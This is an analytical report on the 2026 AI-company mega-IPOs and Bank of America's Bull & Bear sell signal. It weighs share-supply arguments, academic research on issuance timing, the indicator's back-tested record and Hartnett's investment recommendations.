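The autumn's swings in AI shares were a mild test of these fears. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November found that some existing weaknesses made market moves larger, but little of the trouble spread between markets and the UK financial system coped. The Bank was more concerned about the debt. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), it expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, and judged that increasingly complex and opaque financing was making stress more likely to spread from one part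 of the system to another.

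## Do giant share listings come before market falls?

Giant share listings have come before both large rises and large falls, and in most cases the market was higher a year later. Hartnett left the question open in his May note, but there are two separate arguments for expecting a fall.

One explanation is that investors are willing to keep only so much of their wealth in shares, so when companies sell a lot of new stock, buyers have to sell something else to pay for it, and prices drop. Cambridge Associates applies the same reasoning to other companies hoping to list, because investors have "finite risk budgets, portfolio capacity, and attention".

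The other argument is that founders and early backers choose when to list, and they prefer to sell when prices are high. A rush of listings would therefore suggest that the market is overpriced, even if buyers took every share without difficulty.

If large listings hurt the market by adding supply, the damage comes when the new shares reach the market and depends on how many there are. If listings come before falls because companies sell when prices are high, the number of companies selling matters more, and the fall could be years away.

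An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2026) made both arguments four days after Hartnett's note. It compared the three companies' combined valuation of about $4 trillion with the $12.5 trillion, adjusted for inflation, that all US IPOs from 1980 to 2025 were worth. But only a small part of that $4 trillion was for sale.

### How much stock was for sale

Companies usually sell 15–25% of their shares when they list. The best-known estimate of the supply of new shares comes from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. In *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*, Tunguz (2026) calculated in February that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to raise $432 billion if they sold 15% of their shares and $576 billion if they sold 20%. The entire US IPO market raised $469 billion from 2016 to 2025.

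The Miami Herald article repeated this comparison in May as "a decade of IPO activity compressed into three deals". It left out Tunguz's conclusion that ordinary floats were impossible and that the companies would probably sell only 3–8% of their shares, worth $86–230 billion at his valuations.

The plans fell inside that range. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were each looking to raise $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which brought the total with SpaceX's $75 billion to $195 billion. Anthropic eventually raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.38 trillion, according to Renaissance Capital's *All Time Largest Global IPOs by Deal Size*. It sold 5.9% of the company, compared with 4.3% for SpaceX. If they had each floated 15%, SpaceX and Anthropic alone would have raised $468 billion, almost exactly the ten-year total. They actually raised $156 billion, about 0.24% of the value of a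 $65 trillion index.

Companies that are already listed can add to the supply of shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of new stock, more than either IPO raised. Fortune's *AI's mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 7 June, said Alphabet would sell most of it on the open market during the following quarter. A week later, *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) described the money as already raised. Meta's shares fell 5.5% on a report that it might sell tens of billions of dollars of stock.

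Alphabet's sale and the three planned IPOs add up to $280 billion. By 11 June the seven largest US technology companies had lost about $2 trillion of market value since the start of the month. Eastmoney's *高盛：SpaceX、OpenAI等超级IPO不会终结AI牛市* (2026) blamed the loss on fear of too many new shares. Investors selling to raise cash for the new stock can't explain the whole loss, which was about seven times the planned supply. Fear of the sales may still have lowered prices, but other worries about AI that month may have done so too.

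The supply argument is stronger for 2027. Goldman Sachs found that large companies that list with less than 10% of their shares trading have about 46% trading a year later, as lock-ups end. For SpaceX, 46% would be about $800 billion at the IPO price, more than ten times what it sold in June. The bank's strategists expected such increases to add roughly $1 trillion of new supply by 2027. However, shares count toward the float once insiders are free to sell them, even if they don't, so other investors may have to buy less than the full increase.

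Companies also take shares off the market when they buy back their own stock, and forecasts disagree most about the size of these buybacks. Goldman Sachs expected US buybacks to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, while J.P. Morgan strategists put them at $1.5 trillion in Chase's *The IPO wave is historic. So is today's market* (2026). The difference between the two forecasts is larger than all the planned AI share sales combined.

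It isn't clear whether companies were still buying more stock than they sold. Purcell (2026), of the private bank Coutts, wrote that buybacks had exceeded share sales every year since the 2008 financial crisis and would do so again. But Ma quotes Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics as saying that US non-financial companies had already become net sellers in the first quarter, before SpaceX or Alphabet sold any shares.

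Even net selling doesn't always push prices down. The number of technology shares grew by 3–5% a year for several years in the 1990s while prices rose, according to Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian Asset Management in Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), a set of July interviews. The SpaceX, Anthropic and Alphabet sales together equal only about 0.9% of the AI Big 10's market value in May. But if every share in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic came onto the market, the increase would be about 14%, or roughly three to five years of supply at the 1990s pace. Lamont thinks prices would fall at some level of supply, but that nobody knows what that level is.

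Giant listings may hurt smaller companies first. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital warned that an IPO like SpaceX's can "suck up the oxygen in the market" and gave Facebook's 2012 listing as the example. He was concerned that other companies would postpone their own IPOs to avoid competing for attention. That is weak evidence that share prices in general would fall, and the S&P 500 rose 25% in the year after Facebook listed.

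### Bank of America's ten largest listings

For the May note, Hartnett's team tracked an index of each company's home market, not the newly listed stock, for the ten largest IPOs up to that point. *SpaceX And Anthropic Plan To Go Public* (2026) reproduced the results. The table combines these results with Renaissance Capital's dates and deal sizes.

| Company | Date | Raised ($ billion) | Index | 3 months later | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
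|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | Dec 2019 | 25.6 | Tadawul (Saudi Arabia) | −5% | −8% | 0% | +10% |
| Alibaba | Sep 2014 | 21.8 | Shanghai Composite | +32% | +51% | +119% | +38% |
| SoftBank Corp | Dec 2018 | 21.3 | Nikkei | −1% | −2% | 0% | +10% |
| NTT Mobile | Oct 1998 | 18.1 | Nikkei | −2% | +17% | +30% | +23% |
| Visa | Mar 2008 | 17.9 | S&P 500 | +2% | −6% | −34% | −43% |
| AIA | Oct 2010 | 17.8 | Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | +3% | −1% | −8% | −22% |
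| Enel | Nov 1999 | 16.5 | Euro Stoxx 50 | +22% | +36% | +29% | +26% |
| Facebook | May 2012 | 16.0 | S&P 500 | +8% | +5% | +16% | +25% |
| General Motors | Nov 2010 | 15.8 | S&P 500 | +13% | +13% | 0% | +7% |
| ICBC | Oct 2006 | 14.0 | Shanghai Composite | +54% | +102% | +118% | +237% |

Eight of the ten indexes were higher after a year. The median gain was 16.5%. The average was 31%, but it drops to 8% without ICBC.

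Visa's listing is the most alarming row but probably the least informative. Visa went public days after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed (Fortune, 2019). The S&P 500 had peaked five months earlier, and bad mortgages and failing banks explain the losses that followed without Visa's $18 billion share sale. Visa doesn't fit the timing argument well either, since a company trying to sell at the top would have listed in 2007.

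Saudi Aramco's row has a similar problem, because the pandemic began within months of the listing. The Saudi market still ended the year 10% higher.

AIA listed in Hong Kong and General Motors in New York four weeks apart, and they raised similar amounts. A year later, Hong Kong's index was down 22% and the S&P 500 was up 7%, so the size of the IPOs doesn't explain the difference.

Markets were higher 12 months after the Alibaba, ICBC and Enel listings, which Hartnett called "rocket fuel", but each listing came during a boom that ended in a crash. The Shanghai index fell by 37% between the ninth and twelfth months after Alibaba's listing. Chinese shares peaked in October 2007, almost exactly a year after ICBC listed, and lost about 70% over the next year. European markets peaked in March 2000, about four months after Enel's share sale. A longer window would show these crashes, but almost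 any listing looks like a warning if the window is long enough to include the next crash.

Alibaba is an odd test of the supply argument because it sold its shares in New York, so any shortage of money should have affected US shares, not those in Shanghai.

Which ten deals are included also depends on how they are counted. Renaissance Capital treats the Hong Kong and Shanghai halves of Chinese bank listings as separate IPOs. Combining them would add Agricultural Bank of China, which raised $19.2 billion in 2010, and remove General Motors.

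The ten cases in the table are some evidence against a very strong effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one. US shares fall in roughly one year out of four, so two falls in ten is about what chance would produce. If giant listings doubled the risk to 50%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing two falls or fewer. If they raised it to 35%, the chance would be 26%. These calculations assume that the ten cases are independent, which isn't quite true, because AIA and General Motors listed in the same autumn.

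The SpaceX IPO was nearly three times as large as Saudi Aramco's, but the US market has grown too. Relative to that market, SpaceX's sale was smaller than Visa's in 2008, at about 0.11% of the value of the S&P 500 compared with about 0.15%.

Larger samples give similar results, with some sign of weaker returns. J.P. Morgan's strategists found that the S&P 500 rose in the year after two thirds of the 25 largest IPOs in history. They meant this to be reassuring, but the index normally rises in about three years out of four. Many of those listings also took place outside the United States. BCA Research, an investment research firm whose figures Purcell reports, found that the S&P 500 gained about 6% on average in the year after very large IPOs, compared with about 10% normally. It fell in about one in five of those years, no more often than usual.

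### Research on share sales and later returns

Economists have tested the timing argument on much more data, using share sales by all companies. The best-known result comes from Baker and Wurgler, in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, published in 2000. Their measure is the proportion of newly raised money that comes from shares:

equity share = new shares sold / (new shares sold + new debt sold)

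If companies raise $20 billion from shares and $80 billion from bonds in a year, the equity share is 0.20, close to the 1927–96 average of 0.21. Baker and Wurgler used the proportion because companies raise more from both shares and bonds when they have more to build. A shift towards shares suggests that managers think shares are expensive compared with bonds.

After years when the equity share was in its lowest quarter (below 0.14), the US market returned an average of 14% after inflation over the next year. After years in the highest quarter (above 0.27), it lost 6%. Returns were also lower than usual in the second year. The equity share explained only about 12% of the variation in annual returns, though that is a lot for a market forecast.

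Baker and Wurgler concluded that managers were taking advantage of overpriced shares, after considering explanations that didn't involve mispricing. One was that selling shares instead of bonds leaves companies with less debt and makes their shares safer, so investors should accept a lower return. That effect was less than a twentieth of the size needed to explain the low returns. Another was that companies sell shares when investors are content with low returns, because new investment is then cheap to finance. But in that case high investment should also come before low returns, and it didn't.

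Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005), in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?*, argued that the link was an illusion they called pseudo market timing. If managers can't predict the market and simply sell more shares after prices have risen, share sales will be highest near the market's peak. A researcher looking back will then find heavy selling just before a fall, even though the managers didn't know prices had peaked.

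This bias is real, but it shrinks with more years of data. Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006), in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, simulated 50,000 histories in which managers reacted only to past prices. The bias accounted for less than 2% of the equity share's measured effect. Two of the three wrote the original study and were defending their own result, but the simulation directly addresses the criticism.

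Newer data has weakened the evidence further. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, tested the equity share again with returns up to 2020. The link was strong in the first half of the period in both versions of their test, but in the second half it disappeared in one version and reversed in the other. An investor who had relied on it at the time would have made worse forecasts than one who always assumed the average past return. Most other forecasting measures also performed badly. In the published version, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2024), more than a third of the newer measures no longer worked even on the full historical data.

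Even at its strongest, the equity share would not have given a clear warning in 2026. Goldman Sachs expected US companies to sell about $700 billion of shares that year. At that level, the equity share would exceed 0.27 only if companies sold less than about $1.9 trillion of debt. They sold roughly $2 trillion of bonds in 2024, before the heaviest AI borrowing. Lamont reads the preference for debt as a sign that managers think their shares are cheap compared with their bonds. He would worry if companies began selling large amounts of both.

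Jay Ritter, an IPO researcher at the University of Florida, told Goldman Sachs that heavy share sales predict low market returns, but "like most indicators, it works about 52% of the time". Lamont takes the signal more seriously and says it worked well in 2021. He did not think 2026 was an IPO wave, because the big waves had about one IPO every business day. He also warned that waves can last for years, so a wave may mark "the beginning of the bubble".

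That helps to explain how two research teams, both reported by Ma, reached opposite conclusions in the same week of June. Goltermann pointed out that share sales surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and a bear market (a long, deep fall in share prices) followed each time. Deutsche Bank found that over the past 30 years, the S&P 500 typically gained about 8% in the three months after a wave of share sales and more than 20% in the year after. Both can be right, because Goltermann chose years just before a fall, which nobody could have identified at the time, while Deutsche Bank counted whole upswings in share sales. The latest upswing began in early 2023, when companies were selling about $30 billion of shares a quarter, and by June 2026 they were selling about $120 billion. An investor who took the start of that upswing as a signal to sell would have missed more than three years of gains.

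People often confuse this question with a separate finding, that newly listed stocks themselves have poor returns. Lamont says that for 60 years, IPOs have on average lagged the market over their first three years. Ritter says this is mainly true of companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, while larger ones have roughly matched the market after their first day. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

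### The replies from Goldman Sachs and Michael Burry

Ben Snider, Goldman Sachs's chief US equity strategist, made the fullest case against the warning. Eastmoney's Chinese report of 11 June quotes his note as concluding that record share sales would not end the bull market. Snider gave his reasons in an interview recorded on 22 June and published by Goldman Sachs (2026).

Snider noted that the United States was heading for about 100 IPOs in 2026, close to the 25-year average, compared with over 250 in 2021 and almost 400 in 1999. The expected $700 billion of share sales equaled about 1% of the market's value, below the long-term average. (New shares in 1929 amounted to 11.6%, according to Baker and Wurgler.) Buybacks of more than $1 trillion meant that companies would still buy more stock than they sold.

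The second reason is the strongest, and other firms' figures support it. Purcell, using Goldman Sachs data, ranks 2026 only 23rd of the past 30 years for share sales relative to the size of the market. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* forecast even larger sales, with up to $350 billion from IPOs and possibly over $400 billion from companies already listed. It still predicted no serious harm.

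The number of deals is less convincing evidence. Companies now stay private much longer, so enthusiasm that would have produced hundreds of IPOs in 1999 can go into private funding instead. OpenAI raised more than $120 billion privately in early 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Those two sums total more than SpaceX and Anthropic raised in the two largest IPOs in history, and a count of listings includes none of that money.

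Snider acknowledged the weak point in the third reason, saying "the math does get harder in 2027" as lock-ups end. The forecast covers only one year, and small floats push much of the supply into the next. Goldman Sachs also had a stake in the answer, since it is an underwriter (a bank that sells the new shares to investors) for both SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Renaissance Capital.

Michael Burry, who is known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, was less optimistic about the market but reached a similar conclusion. Asked in a Substack chat for subscribers whether the three IPOs would mark the market's top, he answered, "I do not believe they will have that impact". Suresh (2026) published the remarks in *Will SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic Mega IPOs Break The Bull Market?* in the early hours of 22 May, so Burry was not replying to Hartnett's note, though later coverage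 contrasted the two.

Burry's reason was the small floats. If the companies were "truly being IPO'd", he wrote, the supply might change the market's direction, but with so few shares on sale "the market impact is minimal" and the stories investors tell about the companies would matter far more. That argument holds only until the lock-ups end. He rejected the supply argument without calling shares cheap. On 27 May he posted on X that the three IPOs could raise as much, after inflation, as about 300 internet, technology, media and telecoms IPOs did in 2000, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Compares OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX IPO Hype To Dot-Com Bubble*.

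## Where does the 2–3% fall come from, and how reliable is the signal?

The 2–3% is the average loss on world shares in the two to three months after past sell signals from Bank of America's Bull & Bear Indicator. Shares fell after about ten of the 17 signals, more often than would usually happen by chance. But the bank redesigned the indicator in December 2025 and worked out most of that record in hindsight. The signal of 22 May 2026 was wrong about US shares, which were nearly 3% higher three months later.

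### What goes into the indicator

The indicator combines six measures of how much risk investors are taking. BofA Securities listed the percentile of each in January 2026, when the overall reading was 9.3. A percentile of 90 means the measure was higher than it had been 90% of the time.

| Component | What it tracks | Percentile, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund positioning | Hedge funds' bets in futures markets | 76 |
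| Equity flow | Money entering or leaving share funds | 87 |
| Bond flow | Money entering or leaving bond funds, especially riskier ones | 79 |
| Credit market technicals | The extra yield that lenders demand from risky borrowers | 79 |
| Global stock index breadth | How many national markets are above their average recent prices | 90 |
| Fund manager survey | Managers' cash and share holdings | 98 |

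The overall reading isn't a plain average of the percentiles, which would be 8.5. It also doesn't come from the fund manager survey alone, although *The bulls are too bullish* (Edwards, 2025) describes it that way.

Most of these components record buying that has already happened, so the bank reads a high score as a reason to sell. The theory is weak because savers keep supplying new money, so a popular market can stay popular for a long time. The bank treats a signal as lasting one to three months.

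### Why it reached 8.0 in May

The indicator was at 7.6 on 14 May, up from 7.2 a week earlier. *The Bidterms* (Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues, 2026) predicted that it would probably reach 8 within two weeks if the bank's next survey showed fund managers' cash falling from 4.3% to 3.8%, and if investors put $15–20 billion into share funds and about $2 billion into emerging-market and high-yield debt.

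The survey nearly met its condition, with cash at 3.9%. *Fund Managers Make Record Equity Bet* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that the percentage of managers holding more shares than usual, minus the percentage holding fewer, jumped from 13 to 50. Share funds took in only $2.4 billion in the week before the signal, although technology funds received $9 billion. So the signal probably depended heavily on the answers of a few hundred fund managers.

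The signal was marginal. Bank of America's rule is to sell above 8.0, and the reading was 8.0 to one decimal place. The reading rose to 8.5 the following week, according to the bank's *资金流动观察*.

The survey also triggers a separate sell rule when managers' cash is at or below 4%. The two warnings in May therefore came from the same survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The cash rule's record is weak. After the 12 earlier signals since 2011, world shares lost an average of 2.4% over the following month but only 0.7% over three months, according to interactive investor's *Record demand for US shares triggers 'sell' signal*.

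### Is ten out of 17 a good record?

Suppose the indicator is useless and shares fall in a fraction p of all two-to-three-month periods. The chance of at least ten falls after 17 signals is then:

chance = sum over k = 10 to 17 of C(17, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ

Here C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k signals out of 17. If p is 50%, the chance is 31% and the record looks ordinary, but 50% is too high because shares rise more often than they fall. The S&P 500 fell in 28 of the 96 calendar quarters from 2002 to 2025, or 29%. World shares fell slightly more often, and falls are more common over shorter periods, so a fair base rate is 30–35%.

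| How often shares fall anyway | Chance of 10 or more hits in 17 | Chance of 6 or more hits in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 35% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 17% |
| 50% | 31% | 38% |

The last column matters because the 17 signals aren't separate tests. Three of the redesigned indicator's sell readings fall within less than eight months (October 2025, December 2025 and May 2026), and the three-month periods after the first two overlap. Langer (2026), in *Finanshus*, published an extract from a March note by the bank that counts 32 sell signals since 2002. The count of 32 probably includes every time the indicator dropped back below 8, while the count of 17 merges signals that came close together. If the 17 signals contain only as much information as ten independent ones, luck would produce a similar record 5–10% of the time.

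The average loss also suggests that the indicator has some value. World shares normally gain 1–2% in two to three months, so a loss of 2–3% is about four percentage points worse than usual, whereas luck would typically move the average of 17 independent periods by a little under two points.

The record is less impressive after extreme readings. In the three months after readings above 9.3, world shares were flat on average and the S&P 500 lost 1%, according to BofA Securities. If too much optimism causes falls, extreme optimism should cause bigger ones, so these results don't support the theory, though there can't have been many such readings.

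*流动性表演* (Hartnett, Galou and colleagues, December 2025) also gives worst falls of 4%, 6% and 9% within one, two and three months of a signal, compared with less than 2% of gains forgone by selling. Much of the 9% is normal, because an index with no trend and a typical volatility of 16% a year dips on average about 6% below its starting level at some point in any three months.

In May the bank put the worst falls at 15–20%, which is puzzling. World shares lost about a third of their value in February and March 2020, and the bank's history includes an extreme bullish reading that February. Perhaps the signal began early enough for its three months to end before the low, but if it didn't, the worst fall must have been larger than 15–20%.

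### A record that changed with the indicator

The bank redesigned the indicator in December 2025. In *Quiz Show*, Hartnett, Galou and colleagues (2025) wrote that the new version took better account of exchange-traded funds, new hedging strategies and risk-taking in credit markets. They changed some of the data but kept the basic method and the 0–10 scale.

In early 2018 the bank said that a selloff had followed all 11 of the old version's signals since 2002, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America issues its strongest sell signal yet as stocks tumble*. The December 2025 record of 63% from 16 signals amounts to ten hits, one fewer than in 2018, even though it covers almost eight more years. Either the redesign must have changed which dates count as signals, or the bank changed what counts as a hit.

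Business Insider's *A contrarian indicator that flashed before the November stock plunge* (2025) credited the indicator with a sell signal on 1 October 2025, before a November in which the S&P 500 fell by as much as 4%. No client could have acted on that signal, because it came from the new version of the indicator, which didn't exist yet. The version the bank was publishing stood at only 6.3 later that autumn, according to Bank of America's *流动展示*. The signal wasn't a success either, because the S&P 500 was higher one, two and three months later. The index closed at 6,711 on 1 October and ended the year at 6,846.

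A designer who already knows how prices moved can easily choose inputs that would have worked, even unintentionally. The bank acknowledges in its disclaimer that its back-tests have "the full benefit of hindsight".

The indicator's history may have changed again since then. In January, BofA Securities called 9.3 the highest reading since February 2018. In August, *BofA's Hartnett says rotate into defensives as sell signal returns* called 9.7 the highest since 2021, which suggests the indicator was at least that high in 2021. That conflicts with the January statement, so one of the two probably mixes up the old and new versions of the indicator.

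By May 2026, clients had received only two signals from the new version in real time. The December signal eventually worked. When it expired in late March, the S&P 500 was 5% lower than on 17 December. That fall came during a war in Iran that no survey of investors could have predicted, though heavy share holdings may have made it worse. The bank still seems to have counted the signal as a miss, possibly because some of the fall came too late for the two-to-three-month window. The May note gives a hit rate of "~60%", which is closer to ten hits in 17 (59%) than to eleven (65%).

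Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the bank doesn't publish the data. For *Testing a Proxy for the Bank of America Bull & Bear Indicator*, LeCompte had to ask the AI model Claude to estimate monthly values from a chart.

Goepfert (2025), in *A sell signal that isn't*, used public data to test a related Hartnett rule, which was to sell when more than 88% of national share indexes were above their 50-day and 200-day average prices. Goepfert found 28 such signals, with only five losses for the S&P 500 over the following 6–12 months and average returns well above normal. Hartnett's signals cover a shorter period, so this result doesn't rule out a brief dip. But by January 2026 the bank's table of trading rules included only the buy half of this rule, which applies when nearly all markets are below their averages.

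### Shares after 22 May

The S&P 500 was at about 7,450 at the time of the May signal, judging by the 8.8% gain for the year that Hartnett and colleagues reported for US shares. It was higher a month later, when US shares were setting one record after another, according to Zhao (赵). On 24 August, just after the three-month mark, the market ticker on Fitzgerald's *SpaceX Raised $86 Billion and OpenAI Is Next* (2026) showed the index at 7,655, a gain of nearly 3% since May. An investor who had sold in May and held cash would have earned a little under 1%.

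The bank scores the indicator on world shares, and the signal was very likely wrong there too. S&P 500 companies make up about 61% of the MSCI All Country World Index, based on the two concentration figures from Cambridge Associates. The world index would have fallen only if shares elsewhere had lost more than 4%. Such a loss seems unlikely, since the bank's August reading rose partly because more national markets were doing well.

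Adding a miss brings the record to ten hits in 18, or 56%. If shares fall 35% of the time anyway, the chance of doing at least that well by luck rises from about 4% to 6%.

The S&P 500 was still up by a little under 2% on 3 November, at the level quoted earlier from Financial News. The six-month mark came later that month, after a sharp fall in AI shares. The May signal shouldn't be credited with that fall, because it lasts one to three months and had expired by then. The bank measures from the date when a signal begins. Counting instead from August, when the indicator was still in sell territory, would put November within three months, but with a movable starting date almost any fall would count as a hit.

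### Does inflation above 4% hurt shares?

Hartnett's inflation argument uses separate data, from the 11 times since 1934 when annual inflation first passed 4%. He made the argument a week before the sell signal, under the heading "4% and there be dragons". Prices had been rising by about 0.4% a month, which would add up to 4.9% over a year.

Inflation hurts shares partly by pushing up bond yields. If investors demand a return of 8% a year, they will pay $46 today for $100 of profit that arrives in ten years. If they demand 9%, they will pay $42, about 9% less. The same change lowers the value of profit that arrives in two years by less than 2%.

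Taken at face value, the average six-month loss of 6.6% is stronger evidence than the Bull & Bear record. Shares normally gain 3–4% in six months, so the average result was about ten percentage points below normal. By chance alone, an average of 11 cases would typically differ from normal by about 3.5 points.

The three-month average depends heavily on the October 1987 crash. Annual inflation passed 4% in August 1987, so that month should be among the 11 cases under almost any definition, and the S&P 500 lost 30% over the next three months. Without that case, the average three-month loss shrinks from 3.5% to less than 1%. The average six-month loss changes less, shrinking only to about 5.4%. In the most recent case before 2026, inflation passed 4% in April 2021, and the S&P 500 gained 10% over the following six months.

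The bank expected the figure due on 10 June 2026 to be about 4%. Zhao reported that US shares set new records despite the highest inflation in three years. If June is the starting point, the six months run until 10 December, so on 5 December the test had five days left and already included the November sell-off.

Hartnett was right that yields would rise. In *The Bidterms* he expected the 10-year US government bond yield to reach 4.93% by mid-August, half a point higher than in May, because yields had usually risen after a new chair took over at the US Federal Reserve. The yield reached 5.33% in October. Yet the S&P 500 was still above its May level in early November, so higher yields did not end the boom quickly. Rising profit forecasts may explain why. According to the August report on Hartnett's call to buy defensive shares, forecasts for the next 12 months were up 33%, more than enough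 to offset the loss of value in the example above.

### Hartnett's earlier calls

A hit rate for Hartnett's own forecasts would mean little, because he makes many every week and the press repeats the most striking ones. But several from before May 2026 were specific enough to check.

His warning in early 2018 was a good one. He had cautioned for months against the "Icarus trade", his name for overconfident investing. When the indicator reached 8.6, the bank forecast that the S&P 500 would drop about 4% to 2,686 by the end of March. The index ended the quarter at 2,641.

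Hartnett was broadly bearish in 2023, while the S&P 500 rose 24%, according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Rally Is Moving Closer to Sell Signal*. The index returned 26.3% with dividends, and cash returned 5.1%. An investor who followed his view and held cash instead of shares that year would have earned about 21 percentage points less.

By September 2025 he was more patient. His team studied ten share bubbles since 1900 and found that prices rose an average of 244% from low to peak, according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Magnificent 7 Stock Bubble Is Still Growing*. The Magnificent Seven (the AI Big 10 without Broadcom, AMD and Micron) had gained 223% since March 2023, so he concluded that they had "more to go".

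A share that has risen 223% is worth 3.23 times its starting price, and one that has risen 244% is worth 3.44 times. Reaching the average peak would therefore take a further rise of only 6.5%, much less than the 21-point gap suggests. By Hartnett's other measure, prices could rise almost 50%, since past bubbles had ended with shares at about 58 times the previous year's profits and the seven companies were at 39. An average of past peaks is a poor target, though, because some bubbles end well below it.

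The call was right. The seven companies' combined value rose roughly 14% between September and late May, which would put their total gain near 270%, above the average peak.

His forecasts for early 2026 were much worse. In the December note that announced the sell signal, he thought the more likely surprise in the first half of the year was inflation falling to 2% and the 10-year yield to 3.5%. Inflation was 3.8% in April, and the yield was about 4.4% in mid-May. He also expected global profits to grow by 9% in 2026 and no faster, but by late March the consensus forecast was 19%. His May warning about inflation and yields was nearly the opposite of what he had expected five months earlier. Changing his mind was reasonable, but it makes his confidence about how the boom would end less reliable.

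In late March, when the December sell signal expired, Hartnett thought it was too early to buy. His rules showed neither panic about the economy nor investors giving up on shares, according to Langer's extract. The S&P 500 rose about 14.5% from the end of March to 22 May, although the indicator had not come near its buy threshold of 2.

By 14 May Hartnett was noting that the main US semiconductor index was 62% above its average over the past 200 days, a gap he had found only at the peaks of the French Mississippi bubble of 1720 and the dotcom boom. The typical gap at the end of the ten bubbles in his 2025 study was 29%.

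## Which investments did Hartnett set against AI shares, and how have they done?

In his 22 May note, Hartnett favoured emerging markets and commodities for the long term, and consumer shares and small companies that adopt AI for after the bubble. A week later he added long-dated government bonds to his choices for after the bubble. Commodities and bonds both did worse than the S&P 500 over the next few months. A claim that he also recommended India and renewable energy seems mistaken.

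### The recommendations of 22 May

According to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets*, Hartnett's team called emerging markets and commodities "structural bulls", meaning they had reasons to rise for years whatever happened in the short run. Emerging-market shares were already up over 17% for the year, the financial news site Parameter reported, and commodities had been up 62.5%, according to Hartnett and colleagues' note of 14 May.

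The case for commodities probably rests on inflation. GMT8 Press reported Hartnett's warning that if bond yields and oil prices became the main drivers of the market again, the effect would be like a fall of more than 1,000 points, or about 13%, in the S&P 500. Someone who owned oil as well as shares would have some protection against that.

Hartnett's case for emerging markets is harder to follow, because he says in the same note that they are "where the big risk-offs start" (a risk-off is a rush out of risky investments). Both views can be right over different periods, but anyone who bought them in May bought what he expected to fall first. He later used South Korea as an example of rising bond yields ending a bubble. Its government bond yields rose by two percentage points in 18 months, and shares in its largest retail broker, Mirae Asset Securities, fell 65% from their May high.

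Emerging markets are also a doubtful alternative to AI, since TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are among their largest companies. On 29 May only 21 of 1,224 emerging-market stocks were at record highs, an even smaller proportion than in the S&P 500.

Hartnett chose consumer shares because they had done so badly. With every company weighted equally, they had fallen below their lows after the 2008 financial crisis relative to the S&P 500. Equal weighting matters because Amazon and Tesla, both in the AI Big 10, officially belong to a consumer sector. He also saw political pressure to lower living costs. Only 28% of Americans approved of President Trump's handling of inflation, and the government had released about 41 million barrels from its emergency oil reserve since March.

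Hartnett favoured small AI adopters because he thought they would "kill monopolies, duopolies, oligopolies", as he believed small companies had done in the late 1970s after the Nifty Fifty collapsed. Mei's research at Goldman Sachs is evidence against this, since new technologies have tended to strengthen large companies. If AI becomes cheap enough for any firm to buy, a small company may be able to do work that used to need a large staff, but its big competitors can buy the same tools. Hartnett's comparison shows that small companies' shares can do well after a boom in large ones, but not that technology was the cause.

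### Bonds and beaten-down shares

Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Post-bubble* what had worked after big market peaks since 1929. They advised holding long-dated bonds along with defensive shares (companies whose sales hold up in a recession) or sectors that had lagged badly in the bubble's last months. They called their approach to shares "long humiliation, short hubris", which means buying the losers and betting against the winners.

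The evidence for bonds was that the 10-year US yield fell by about half a percentage point, on average, in the six months after a peak. A fall from 4.4% to 3.9% would raise the price of a 10-year bond by about 4%. A 30-year bond would gain about 8% if its yield fell from 5% to 4.5%, because the buyer locks in the higher rate for longer. Those gains are small next to the losses on shares in a crash.

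The average also includes an exception, the January 1973 peak in shares. Inflation was rising then, and the 10-year yield rose from about 6.5% to about 7.1% over the next six months. Hartnett expected inflation to reach 4–5% in 2026, so 1973 may be a better guide than peaks when inflation was low.

For shares, the strongest example is 2000. The Nasdaq index fell 60% in the year after its peak, while utilities gained 25% and makers of everyday consumer goods gained 24%. The evidence from 1929 is more mixed. Utilities, telecoms, industrial companies and banks had led that boom, and all except telecoms did worse than the market over the next six months. Betting against the leaders would mostly have made money, though utilities were a bad choice in 1929 and a good one in 2000. The rule is to buy whatever lagged during the boom, so the industries can differ from one boom to the next.

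Timing is the main difficulty with the bond advice. If a surge in yields ended the boom, as Hartnett expected, an investor who bought bonds before the peak would lose money first. In 2026, the 10-year yield rose from about 4.4% in mid-May to 5.33% in early October, which would have cut the price of a 10-year bond by about 7%. If shares had peaked then and yields had fallen by the usual half a point, the May buyer would still have been down about 3%, before counting interest.

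### Did he recommend India, renewables and critical minerals?

The news site NewsBytes summarised Hartnett's warning and listed India, renewable energy and critical minerals among his alternatives to AI, but none of the fuller accounts of the note attributes that list to him. GMT8 Press and *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* mention emerging markets and commodities in general. Jackson and the Miami Herald article don't mention India or renewables.

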